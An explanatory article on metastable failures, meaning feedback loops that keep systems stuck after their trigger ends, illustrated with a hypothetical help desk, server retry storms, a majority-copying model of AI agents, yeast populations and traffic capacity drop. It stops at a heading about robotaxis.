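# AI Feedback Loops That Stay in a Failed State After the Trigger Is Gone

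## What it means for a failure to outlast its cause

Many systems break under pressure and recover once it lifts, but some stay broken. A surge or a fault pushes them into a bad state, and their own reactions keep them there after the surge passes or somebody repairs the fault. Software engineers call this a metastable failure. Ecologists have discussed a closely related idea, alternative stable states, since the late 1960s (Beisner et al., 2003).

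A hypothetical help desk shows how a failure can outlast its cause. The desk has ten staff, and each problem takes six minutes to solve, so they can handle 100 callers an hour. On an ordinary day 80 call each hour, and nobody waits long. Callers who have been on hold for ten minutes hang up and ring again, and they give up for the day after four tries. When a caller hangs up, the phone system keeps their place in the line and marks it "missed". When that entry reaches the front, a staff member has to open it, dial the number, get no answer and write a note, which takes three minutes. The line holds 100 entries, including missed ones, and anyone who rings while it is full hears the engaged tone.

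One morning the company sends out a wrong bill, and 160 people ring between nine and ten. The line grows until the wait passes ten minutes. Callers start hanging up, and the staff spend more of their time on missed calls. By ten the line is full. The company has corrected the bill by then, and new callers are back to 80 an hour, which the desk handled without trouble the day before. But each of them tries four times, making 320 calls an hour, and the ten staff can clear only 200 missed calls an hour, so the line stays full. Each call takes half an hour to reach the front, and the caller hung up twenty minutes earlier, so the staff work constantly until closing time without helping anyone.

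Real callers do ring back. Missouri's call centres for food benefits, where applicants must complete an interview, lost 54.5 percent of their calls on average, according to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), and one plaintiff in the resulting court case had dialled ten times in three days. Redialling made the congestion there worse, but it would not be enough to keep the invented desk in its failed state. In the paper's model, an abandoned call takes no staff time, and the lines stay overloaded only while new demand exceeds what the staff can complete. The invented desk stays in its failed state because of the three wasted minutes. *Service systems with slowdowns* (Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, 2015) reports a similar result from a standard call-centre model, changed so that service slows down when the system is crowded. With a strong enough slowdown, the modelled system switches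 at random between good and poor performance.

### The parts of a lasting failure

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its own input. At the help desk, waiting makes people hang up, hanging up creates extra work, and the extra work makes people wait. This is positive feedback, which amplifies a change. Negative feedback opposes a change. On an ordinary morning, for example, the desk has enough spare capacity that a line that has grown a little soon shrinks again. A system with two stable states needs both kinds. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) explain in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* that negative feedback holds the system near each state, while positive feedback creates the boundary between them.

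The wrong bill is the trigger, the temporary event that pushes a system into a bad state. The cycle of waiting, hanging up and redialling is the sustaining loop, the feedback that keeps it there after the trigger ends. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) treats the loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failure. For example, flu among the staff would also have filled the line.

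For the failure to last, something from the morning must also remain in the afternoon. This is the stored state, which here consists of the entries in the line and the people still trying to get through. In software it may be a queue or a cache (a store of recent answers kept for reuse), and in a machine-learning system it may be the training data.

At 80 new callers an hour the desk is bistable, meaning that under the same outside conditions it can settle into either a short line or a full one, depending on its history. It also shows hysteresis, or dependence on the path taken. With these figures, the line fills up when new callers pass 100 an hour and clears by itself only when they fall below 50. Between those levels, a desk with a short line runs well until something disturbs it. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, call this condition vulnerable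 and note that operators often choose it because it is more efficient than keeping a wide margin.

The software version closely resembles the telephone one. *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, by the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, describes servers that keep completing requests after the clients have stopped waiting. Throughput looks excellent, but goodput, the rate of useful work completed, is zero, a state Brooker calls "up, but down." In October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud stayed down for hours after engineers had repaired the fault that began the outage.

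Overload is the usual form, but there are others. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the pattern more broadly, as self-sustaining bad behaviour after a finite shock. The paper traces it to components that are each stabilising on their own but destabilise one another when connected. In an incident at a large gaming platform, the symptom was that the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

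### Four cases that look alike

At eleven o'clock, the bill is correct and the number of new callers is back to normal, but the help desk's service is still terrible. Four different conditions would look like this.

A failure that outlasts its cause may just be slow to recover. The backlog shrinks by itself, and the system returns to normal without intervention. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that receives 9.5 requests a second and can process 10. If clients never retry, a backlog drains in time proportional to its length. A backlog of 100 requests shrinks by 0.5 requests a second, so it clears in about 200 seconds.

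The bad state may also sustain itself. Alvaro and colleagues kept the same server and normal load, but let clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times. They then simulated a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second. The queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended, three times as long as a plain backlog of that size would take to clear.

The same system can recover from one shock and stay in a failed state after a stronger one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30, with a retry every four steps. After a mild surge, the server recovered, and goodput briefly rose. After a stronger surge, the backlog grew without limit. A quick recovery from one surge therefore does not prove that a system is safe from stronger ones.

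*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, separates self-sustaining states that some later input can undo from those that no later input can. Its example of the second kind is a toy server that handles three requests a round and has room for ten in its queue. A single spike of ten requests fills the queue. In every round after that, three retransmitted copies replace the three requests the server has just handled, so the queue never drains, even if no new requests arrive. The help desk is an example of the first kind, since it would recover after a quiet enough afternoon.

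Path dependence is different because early chance fixes the outcome, and crossing a threshold can't reverse it. Suppose the company opens two help lines with equally good staff, and each new customer rings the line that a randomly chosen earlier customer used. If each line starts with one customer, the split between them settles in the long run, and every split is equally likely. One line may end up swamped while the staff of the other sit idle. This is also a bad result that history produced and that persists, but the possible splits form a continuous range, each as durable as the next, with no boundary between a bad state and a good one.

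The last case is permanent loss, where the information needed for recovery is gone. Suppose someone deletes the customer accounts during the busy hour and there is no copy. The line may be empty by noon, but the staff still cannot help anybody, even though no loop keeps the failure going. If a backup turns up later, the loss was not permanent.

### How to tell them apart

A three-step test separates the cases. The tester returns outside conditions to their earlier level, waits longer than the backlog needs to clear, and then changes only the stored state to see whether the system recovers and stays recovered.

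New callers have been reaching the help desk at 80 an hour since ten. The staff can serve 100 an hour, so they would shorten a full line of 100 patient callers by 20 an hour and clear it in five hours. The manager waits until after three and finds the line still full, which rules out slow recovery. The manager then clears the line and asks everyone still trying to get through to call back tomorrow. The next caller gets through at once, and the line stays short until closing time, with the same staff and the same 80 new callers an hour. The desk had been in a self-sustaining bad state, and clearing the line was a reset, which means clearing or replacing the stored state.

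| Case | After outside conditions return and the wait is over | After a change to the stored state alone |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | The system has recovered | No change needed |
| Self-sustaining bad state | Still bad | A small change fades and the bad state returns; a large enough one leads back to normal, and normal lasts |
| Path dependence | Still bad | The system stays roughly where the change puts it; after a fresh start, chance picks a new outcome |
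| Permanent loss | Still bad | No change that anyone can make from what is left helps; recovery needs new information from outside |

A complete fresh start can help under both bistability and path dependence, so a partial change distinguishes them better. A bistable system pushed partway to the good state either falls back or continues there on its own, whereas the two help lines would keep whatever split they were given.

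Farahbakhsh and colleagues formally defined nearly the same idea in 2025. Their definition compares two copies of a system that receive the same input, one starting from the system's initial state and the other from the suspect state. The suspect state is metastable if some endless input makes their outputs keep differing forever. Ecologists developed an experimental version of this idea decades earlier. Beisner et al. distinguish shifts caused by a change in the system's own variables, such as the size of a population, from shifts caused by a change in its surrounding conditions. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations without intervention can only hint at alternative stable states.

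Each step of the test is easy to get wrong, starting with deciding which conditions are external. Schröder and colleagues count a condition as external only if it affects the system but is not affected by it. A new customer with a problem is therefore external to the help desk, while a customer redialling for the third time is part of the system. The phone log counts both kinds of call together. A manager who sees 320 calls an hour in the log will conclude that the rush has never ended and look for its cause in the wrong place. Daw and colleagues had to estimate new demand from the total number of calls in Missouri's data because the call centres did not track redials.

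People also stop observing too soon to tell whether a state will last. Schröder and colleagues reviewed 35 ecological experiments and required each state to last for at least one complete turnover of its organisms. Thirteen experiments showed alternative stable states, eight showed their absence, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Alternative stable states appeared in ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments, so a result from a controlled set-up may not hold outside it. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015) adds that slow change can obscure a system's true state.

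The word "only" in the test is hard to satisfy. If the manager had cleared the line without asking people to ring tomorrow, dozens would have rung back at once and could have filled it again, and the reset would have seemed not to work. Part of the stored state was the callers' intention to get through. In real outages, engineers trying to restore service make several changes at once. Huang and colleagues found that in more than 55 percent of the incidents they collected from public reports, the remedy included load shedding, or refusing some requests so that the rest can be served. A recovery after load shedding is good evidence of a loop if the system had failed to recover under the earlier, normal load, but it is not the clean comparison the test requires, because the load has also changed.

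### Two meanings of "metastable"

In physics, a metastable state is long-lived but not permanent. Examples include a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill and water vapour that has cooled past the point where it should condense. The term is neutral in physics, but in computing it refers to a failure in which a sustaining loop keeps a system in a degraded state after the trigger is gone. Brooker had earlier called the same problem bistability.

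Alvaro and colleagues connect the two meanings. In their model of a server with retries, the nearly empty queue and the full queue are both metastable in the physicist's sense, but only the full one is a failure. They also prove that a full queue will eventually drain with probability one, because a long enough run of quiet moments must occur by chance. The wait may be too long to help an operator, however. For a model of two linked servers, based on an industrial service, they calculated that it would take about ten million seconds, nearly four months, for the system's state to stop depending on where it started. In a system with any randomness, then, "self-sustaining" means lasting far longer than the backlog can explain, but not necessarily forever.

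AI systems have many feedback loops that could sustain a failure. Clients of a slow model server retry, agents read their own earlier output, and recommenders learn from clicks that their own suggestions produced. But a loop alone does not show that a system can stay in a failed state. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved in 2025 that every metastable state in their model requires a feedback cycle, and they noted that a plain queue has a cycle but no metastable state. The remaining question for each system is whether anyone has shown it staying in a failed state in deployment after the trigger was gone, and what brought it back.

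## How a feedback loop comes to have two stable states

A failure lasts only if the feedback loop is weak while the system works and strong once the system fails. Two small models show how such a loop creates a good and a bad state under the same conditions, and at what point one of those states disappears. The first model describes a service that receives more work when it is failing, and the second describes a group whose members copy the majority.

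### Work that multiplies during a failure

Suppose that a missed call at the help desk now takes up the full six minutes of staff time, as much as an answered one. The desk can still handle 100 calls an hour. While the line is short, each caller rings once, so the desk can handle up to 100 new callers an hour. That rate is its collapse threshold, the level of pressure above which the good state no longer exists.

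Once the wait passes ten minutes, each caller rings four times, and every attempt takes staff time. The amplification factor, the units of work a failing system receives for each unit of real demand, is therefore four. A failing desk can catch up only if there are fewer than 100/4, or 25, new callers an hour. This limit is its recovery threshold, the level below which pressure must fall for the bad state to disappear.

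At 60 callers an hour, either state can persist. With a short line, the desk handles 60 calls an hour and has room for 40 more. With a long line, it gets 240 calls an hour and falls further behind. The boundary between the two states is a ten-minute wait, or about 17 people in line. With the original three-minute missed calls, four tries take only as much staff time as two answered calls, so that desk recovered below 50 callers an hour.

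Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this rule: no temporary trigger can cause a lasting failure if the load is below the system's normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. The amplification includes lost capacity as well as extra work. If the staff also slowed to half speed under pressure, the desk's amplification factor would be eight and its threshold 12.5. A limit of two retries can at most triple the work, whereas unlimited retries leave no safe load. One database cluster in their collection was running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity when a severe trigger hit it, and it recovered without intervention.

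The rule gives a load that is certainly safe, but the true recovery threshold can be much higher. The server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated handles ten requests a second, and its clients try each request up to four times, so under the rule recovery is certain only below 2.5 requests a second. In the simulation, the server recovered when the load was cut from 9.5 to 8. This is probably because a queue of 100 requests means a wait of about ten seconds, barely longer than the nine-second timeout, so many requests still succeeded and the clients did not use all their retries.

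Between the two thresholds, how long the trigger lasts matters as well as its size. Huang and colleagues showed that a surge does no lasting harm if it ends while the amplification is still smaller than capacity divided by normal load. For the desk at 60 callers an hour, that limit is 100/60, or about 1.7 calls per person. A surge stays below this limit if it ends before many people have hung up and redialled.

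The 100/4 rule assumes that abandoned calls still use staff time. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (Ding, Remerova and colleagues, 2013) found that large call centres where abandoned calls use no staff time have exactly one steady state for each level of demand.

The model also includes people who call again after being served. These calls add the same proportion of extra work whether the line is long or short. If a fifth of the people served call again each time, each person makes 1.25 calls on average, so a desk that can handle 100 calls an hour can take 80 new people an hour, whatever happened earlier in the day. When the number of calls per person is constant, it lowers the single threshold, but when it grows during a failure, two thresholds appear.

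The backlog must also have time to drain. At 24 new callers an hour, the failing desk faces 96 calls and can handle 100, so its line shrinks by four an hour. Starting from 100 entries, it would need about 21 hours to bring the wait below ten minutes. A manager who wants the desk working again by the afternoon has to cut demand far below 25 new callers an hour or clear the line.

### Failed work that creates new work

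Some failures create new tasks instead of repeating old ones. A program may act on an unchecked result, for example, and its mistakes then need further work. In the model of van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, each item that misses its deadline goes out unchecked and creates *a* further items on average. When the system is failing completely, every item misses its deadline. One original item then leads to *a* new ones, those lead to *a*² more, and so on. For *a* below 1, the total is

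1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + … = 1/(1 − *a*).

This is the amplification factor, so the recovery threshold is capacity multiplied by (1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.5, the work doubles, and the system recovers only when new work falls below half its capacity. If *a* is 0.75, the work quadruples, as at the help desk.

When *a* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value. Each generation of failed items is on average at least as large as the last, so the work sustains itself even if demand falls to zero. To recover, the operator must either remove the backlog or reduce *a*, for instance by checking results before other programs use them. If *a* is 1.2 and the checks stop half of the failed items from creating work, *a* falls to 0.6, and the system can recover once demand is below 40 percent of capacity.

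To test the model, van Rooyen built a small pipeline in which one worker solved real systems of equations, about 1,354 a second. A task that missed its deadline stayed in the queue and created 0.5 new tasks on average. In eight runs, the pipeline collapsed when the load rose to between 69 and 80 percent of capacity, with a median of 72 percent. It recovered only when the load fell to about 16 percent. Because van Rooyen built in the feedback, the experiment shows that the model holds under real timing and irregular service, but not that deployed AI systems behave this way.

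The calculated recovery threshold was 50 percent. When the load fell below that level, the pipeline still had a backlog, which had peaked at about 18,000 tasks, and the load kept falling while the backlog drained. An experiment that lowers the load steadily can therefore make the gap between the thresholds look wider than it is.

### A population that copies its majority

The second model has no queue. Each member of a group supports either a good option, A, or a bad one, B. The balance of opinion, *m*, is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Members reconsider one at a time, after seeing what all the others support. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took the equation for this process from the physics of magnets and fitted it to the choices of nine language models. A member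 picks A with probability

½ {1 + tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *b* is the strength of copying and *h* is the bias towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. With these probabilities, new choices have an average balance of tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]. The group stops changing when that equals the balance it already has:

*m* = tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)].

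Let *b* be 2 and *h* be 0.1. If *m* is −0.1, then *m* + *h* is zero, new choices split evenly, and the balance rises. If *m* is −0.3, new choices average tanh(−0.4), or about −0.38, so the group drifts further towards B. Solving the equation numerically gives stable states near 0.97 and −0.93 and a tipping point near −0.20.

About 99 percent of the group supports A in the good state, and between 3 and 4 percent does in the bad state. The tipping point is 40 percent support for A. Every member leans slightly towards A, yet if 70 percent start out supporting B, almost everyone ends up supporting B. The stored state is the current set of opinions, so the group can stay in the bad state even if no member remembers anything.

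A temporary trigger can move the group from one state to the other. De Marzo and colleagues derived a formula for how many committed members, who never change their minds, this takes. With *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it gives about 28 committed supporters of B for every 100 ordinary members. Once the group has switched to B, it stays there even if the committed members leave. Switching it back in the same way takes only about 11 committed supporters of A per 100 ordinary members, because the bias favors A.

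### The fold, where a state disappears

A permanent change in *b* or *h* can remove the bad state. As the bias towards A grows, the bad state and the tipping point move towards each other until they merge and vanish. Mathematicians call this merger of a stable and an unstable state a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The table gives the positions for *b* = 2. The last column shows how many rounds a small disturbance to the bad state takes to shrink by 63 percent. One round is the time in which each member reconsiders once on average.

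| Bias *h* | Bad state | Tipping point | Rounds to recover from a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.93 | −0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | −0.87 | −0.43 | 1.9 |
| 0.26 | −0.77 | −0.63 | 5.4 |
| 0.27 | None | None | Not applicable |

The exact limit follows from the shape of the curve. On a graph, the steady states are the points where the curve tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)] meets the straight line *m*. At the fold the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope there as well as the same value. The slope of the line is 1, and the slope of the curve is *b*(1 − tanh²[*b*(*m* + *h*)]). Since tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)] equals *m* wherever they meet, the condition becomes

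*b*(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = ±*s*, where *s* = √(1 − 1/*b*).

The bad state disappears at *m* = −*s*. Putting this into the original equation gives −*s* = tanh[*b*(*h* − *s*)]. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides and rearranging gives the critical bias:

*h*_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*b*.

For *b* = 2, *s* is about 0.71 and *h*_c is about 0.27. A group stuck in the bad state at *h* = 0.1 can escape if the bias rises above about 0.27, or if copying weakens until *b* is below about 1.37, where the critical bias falls to 0.1. With *b* and *h* unchanged, the group needs a push past the tipping point, from under 4 percent support for A to more than 40. The push can be temporary, but the group remains as vulnerable to the next trigger as before.

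The model also shows hysteresis. By symmetry, the good state exists until the bias falls below −0.27. If the bias drops from 0.1 to −0.3 long enough for the group to move to B, restoring it to 0.1 does not return the group to the good state, because the bad state still exists at that bias.

### Why many loops have only one stable state

Members copy one another whenever *b* is above zero, but the group is bistable only if *b* is above 1. Below 1, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they meet once, and the group always returns to the option its bias favours. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* describes a similar requirement for signalling inside cells, where bistability generally needs a positive or double-negative feedback loop and at least one step that responds very steeply to its input.

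In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) proved a comparable result for two people who must keep deciding whether to repair misunderstandings. If the feedback strength is 4 or less, their willingness to repair has one stable level. Above 4 it can have two, and repair then collapses at a higher burden of misunderstanding than the one at which it returns. The gap between these thresholds widens as the feedback grows. At a strength of 6, repair collapses when the burden rises above 1.14 and returns when it falls below 0.86. At a strength of 10, it collapses above 1.36 and returns below 0.64.

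For tasks with deadlines, the requirement depends on the length of the deadline. In van Rooyen's model, the system has two stable states only if *a* exceeds 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the deadline divided by the average time a task takes. With a deadline of one task time, each late task must create more than half a new task. With a deadline of eight task times, it must create more than one ninth. Below these values the system still gets overloaded, but it fails and recovers at the same load.

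Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that their simulated server no longer stayed in a failed state if clients waited longer after each unsuccessful attempt. Serving original requests before retries can also keep a server from staying in that state, without the delay that longer waits cause. A service whose clients retry failed requests is therefore not necessarily bistable, whether it runs a website or an AI model.

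### Escape by chance

The copying equation describes a very large group. In a small one, a few unusual choices can push the share picking A past the tipping point. Suppose a group of ten is in the bad state, where each member has a 3.5 percent chance of picking A. If all ten chose again at once, at least four would pick A about once in 3,800 attempts, and four is enough to reach the tipping point. With 100 members, the chance that at least 40 would pick A is less than one in 10³⁰. Members who reconsider one at a time can escape more easily, since each change influences the next, but the expected wait still grows very quickly with the size of the group.

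Chance can also push a system out of its good state. Van Rooyen simulated groups of workers that shared incoming tasks and the new work created by failures, at a load where both states were possible. With up to four workers, the good state lasted a median of about 12,000 times the average task length. With eight workers the median was 35,000, and with 16 the good state lasted the full 200,000 in all eight runs. Chance probably explains why the real pipeline, which had a single worker, always collapsed below its calculated threshold of 80.3 percent of capacity.

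This complicates testing because a small copy of a system may recover by chance from a failure that would last far longer in the full-sized system, or may fail under a load that the full-sized system would survive.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Near a fold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In the copying model, a small deviation shrinks at a rate of 1 − *b*(1 − *m*²) per round, and this rate reaches zero exactly at the fold. That is why the recovery time in the table rises from 1.4 rounds to 5.4. The table follows a bad state about to vanish, but a good state slows in the same way before a collapse. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains that recovery time can therefore indicate how close a system is to a threshold. Fluctuations may also grow larger and last longer, because each disturbance is still fading when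 the next arrives.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) demonstrated this with yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside the cell, so each cell also feeds its neighbours, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Each day the researchers kept only a small fraction of each population, such as one part in 750 for a dilution factor of 750, and moved it into fresh food. A higher dilution factor therefore acted like a higher death rate.

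Dai and colleagues first mapped the two states by starting populations at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense populations survived and sparse ones died out, and beyond that range all of them collapsed. They then followed at least 46 populations at each setting for five days. The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a factor of around 1,000. Above 1,200, the time over which the fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. This is strong evidence because the experiments had located the threshold independently of the warning signs.

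The signal is harder to use outside the laboratory. A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, put the tipping point at a factor of about 1,505 and noted that measurements become noisier and take longer as a population approaches it. Van Rooyen adds that a small system may leave its current state by chance before anyone has collected enough data to see it slowing down. Litchiowong studied 652 conversations between Wikipedia editors and found more variability in those that turned hostile, but the differences were small, and the data could not show that a fold had caused them.

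The warning can also fail completely when the damage comes from one large push. Dai and colleagues gave yeast populations a one-day salt shock at dilution factors between 250 and 825. Populations at the lower factors recovered, while those at the higher ones died out. Fluctuations had begun to grow substantially only at factors above 825. The populations that died were still far from the fold, but the salt pushed them below the density they needed to survive. The help desk's wrong bill was the same kind of shock. Demand had been an ordinary 80 callers an hour until that morning, so the manager had no gradual approach to a threshold to notice.

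## Traffic jams that outlast the rush that caused them

Engineers have measured the same kind of gap between collapse and recovery on real roads as in the hypothetical help desk. A queue on a motorway usually lets fewer cars through than the road was carrying just before the queue formed. The jam can therefore last at a level of traffic that the road handled without trouble an hour earlier.

### How a queue lowers a road's capacity

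Density is the number of cars on each kilometre of road, and flow is the number that pass a given point in an hour. *Traffic Flow Theory* (Maerivoet and De Moor, 2008) explains how engineers use these quantities to treat traffic rather like a fluid. Flow equals density times average speed, so if a lane holds 15 cars per kilometre and they travel at 100 kilometres an hour, the flow is 1,500 cars an hour. Adding cars raises the flow at first, but eventually drivers have to slow down so much that each extra car lowers the flow. At 75 cars per kilometre and 20 kilometres an hour, it is 1,500 again. The curve relating flow to density rises to a peak, which is the road's capacity, and then falls.

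A jam lasts because the queue changes how people drive, which makes the collapse and recovery thresholds differ. That curve alone is not enough. If a narrow stretch of road always let 2,000 cars an hour through, a queue in front of it would grow whenever more than 2,000 arrived and shrink whenever fewer did, so the two thresholds would be the same.

Suppose a driver on a crowded road changes lanes. The driver behind brakes a moment late and so has to brake harder, and the next driver harder still, until somebody stops. Cars join the slow patch at the back and leave it at the front, where drivers have to speed up again and some respond late. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, used drones to film two busy roads in Nanjing and tracked every car. In one group of cars, two drivers began to accelerate about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds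 later than a normal reaction time would explain. Each delay opened a gap in front of the car, so the road ahead carried fewer cars. Any driver can hesitate like this at times, not only timid ones.

The resulting loss of flow, called the capacity drop, completes a loop that sustains the jam. The queue is the loop's stored state. It makes drivers stop and start, which opens gaps between cars, and those gaps keep the queue from draining.

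In earlier studies that Han and colleagues reviewed, the drop ranged from 3 to 18 percent of capacity, depending on the site. At a single merge it varied from 5 to 18 percent over time. It tends to be smaller on roads with more lanes, and larger in jams that travel backwards along the road than in queues at a fixed bottleneck. Han and colleagues attribute this last difference to how drivers' delays interact. When a driver further ahead also hesitates, the slowdown spreads back and uses up part of the gap that a hesitant driver behind has opened, so two delays can reduce capacity by less than twice as much as one.

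### How far demand must fall

Suppose one lane can carry 2,000 cars an hour and normally gets 1,900. For half an hour, 2,200 cars an hour arrive, and a queue forms at once. The table shows how long the queue takes to clear after the surge at three levels of demand.

| Capacity drop | Flow out of the queue (cars an hour) | Queue after the rush | If demand returns to 1,900 | If demand falls to 1,700 | If demand falls to 1,500 |
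|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100 cars | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 3% | 1,940 | 130 cars | 3¼ hours | 33 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10% | 1,800 | 200 cars | Queue keeps growing | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| 18% | 1,640 | 280 cars | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing | 2 hours |

With a 10 percent drop in capacity, the jam sustains itself at any demand between 1,800 and 2,000 cars an hour. Below 1,800, it clears slowly. That range is narrow compared with the help desk's. Huang and colleagues count lost capacity as amplification. By that measure, a drop of 3 to 18 percent gives a factor of 1.03 to 1.22, whereas the help desk's callers produced a factor of four. Traffic usually falls a long way after a rush hour, so many jams that outlast the rush are probably clearing slowly rather than sustaining themselves.

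Cao, Nilsson and Coogan (2021), in *On the Impact of the Capacity Drop Phenomenon*, built the same asymmetry into a model where each stretch of road becomes congested at one density and recovers only at a lower one. They used it to study ramp meters, the signals that hold cars back at motorway entrances. They proved that, on a road of two stretches under heavy demand, a controller can gain by admitting fewer cars for a while. Throughput falls until the jam clears, then settles at a higher level than is possible with a controller that ignores the capacity drop. This works only if the traffic already on the motorway is light enough for the jam to clear once the ramp is closed.

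### How much of the loop is real

The classic evidence for traffic hysteresis comes from aerial observations that Treiterer and Myers published in 1974. They found that speed plotted against density followed one curve while cars were slowing down and another while they were speeding up, forming a loop. But each point on such a plot is an average over a stretch of road, and averaging can itself produce loops when traffic is changing. The traffic engineer Jorge Laval argued in 2011 that measurements of unsteady traffic had exaggerated the hysteresis.

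Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) show in *Hysteresis Behind A Freeway Bottleneck With Location-Dependent Capacity* that a plot of a road's average flow against the number of cars on it can form a loop even if drivers behave the same way before and after a jam. For example, a road might end in a bottleneck with a constant capacity of 1,800 cars an hour. While the queue is growing, perhaps 2,000 cars an hour are arriving behind it, and when the queue covers half the road, the average flow is 1,900. Later, the queue is shrinking because only 1,600 cars an hour are arriving. When the road again holds the same number of cars, the average flow is about 1,700. The plot forms a loop because the same number of cars corresponds to two different average flows, even though the bottleneck has lost no capacity.

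A loop in averaged data is therefore poor evidence that a jam sustains itself. This does not refute the 1974 observations, and Hammerl and colleagues warn against confusing the two effects. The flow out of a queue is better evidence, because an observer can count the cars at one point as they leave. The road beyond that point must be clear, or the count will reflect another jam. At one of the Nanjing sites, congestion from a second bottleneck about 2.5 kilometres ahead spread back into view, leaving Han and colleagues with only five usable samples of five minutes each.

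Another objection, made by Kim and Coifman in 2013, is that drivers tolerate unusually short gaps for a while after another car moves in front of them, so flow briefly exceeds what the road can sustain. If so, part of the capacity drop is a return to the true capacity. Traffic counts on many roads leave little doubt that flow falls when a queue forms, but it is less certain how long the higher flow would have lasted undisturbed, and so how wide the truly bistable range is.

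### One car against a wave

Jams can also form on a road with no bottleneck. In a Japanese experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 people drive round a circular track, each following the car in front, and stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstruction. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Tadaki's group varied the number of cars and found that the waves depended on density.

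In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the set-up with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. They told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. In three runs, a wave appeared after 79, 55 and 161 seconds. One car then began to hold the average speed of the traffic instead of closing every gap. The space in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car slowed, so the cars behind no longer had to copy each stop and start.

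| Who set the controlled car's speed | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed from an observer | −80.8% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained human driver, with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | −54.7% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they compare the first period with a wave against the best period under control. Driving was clearly smoother in all three runs, but the gain in throughput is doubtful. In the first run, throughput was highest after the human driver had taken over again, at 2,133 cars an hour compared with 2,085 in the best controlled period.

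In both runs where the controlled car went back to ordinary driving, the wave returned. At that density, smooth traffic is unstable without a controlled car, and small variations grow into a wave. The ring was therefore not a bistable system stuck in its bad state, because traffic in such a system should have stayed smooth once the controlled car had smoothed it. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary driving can create and maintain a jam, but it cannot show a jam outlasting its trigger, because the cause, too many cars for the space, was present throughout.

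In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analyses one of those cars as it met one traffic wave, using trajectories from 276 roadside cameras. The variance in speed was 52 percent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind it than among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was 5 percent higher than in front.

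Such an effect is harder to establish on an open road. On the ring, the researchers could watch the same drivers with and without control. On the highway, the cars ahead and behind have different drivers, people change lanes, and a wave may weaken for some other reason. Hayat and colleagues checked another lane with no automated car, and the wave there continued through the whole stretch, which makes coincidence less likely. Still, the result comes from one car and one wave and cannot be extended to the whole fleet. Lower variance means smoother driving, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more cars get through or that the jam ends earlier.

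The project also had to prevent a possible feedback loop inside the automated car. When the controller had no information about traffic further ahead, it set a target speed from the recent speed of the car in front, measured by a front radar. Bends, slopes and faults could interrupt the radar signal, and the team lost it several times during the experiment. If the controller kept using the last measured speed, the car might drive too slowly and fall so far behind that the radar could no longer detect the car in front. Without a new measurement, it would stay slow even on a straight, flat road. The lost signal is the trigger, and the stored speed is the state that remains. The designers prevented this by making the controller gradually increase the stored gap, so that the car sped up until it detected traffic again.

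### Robotaxis in a blackout

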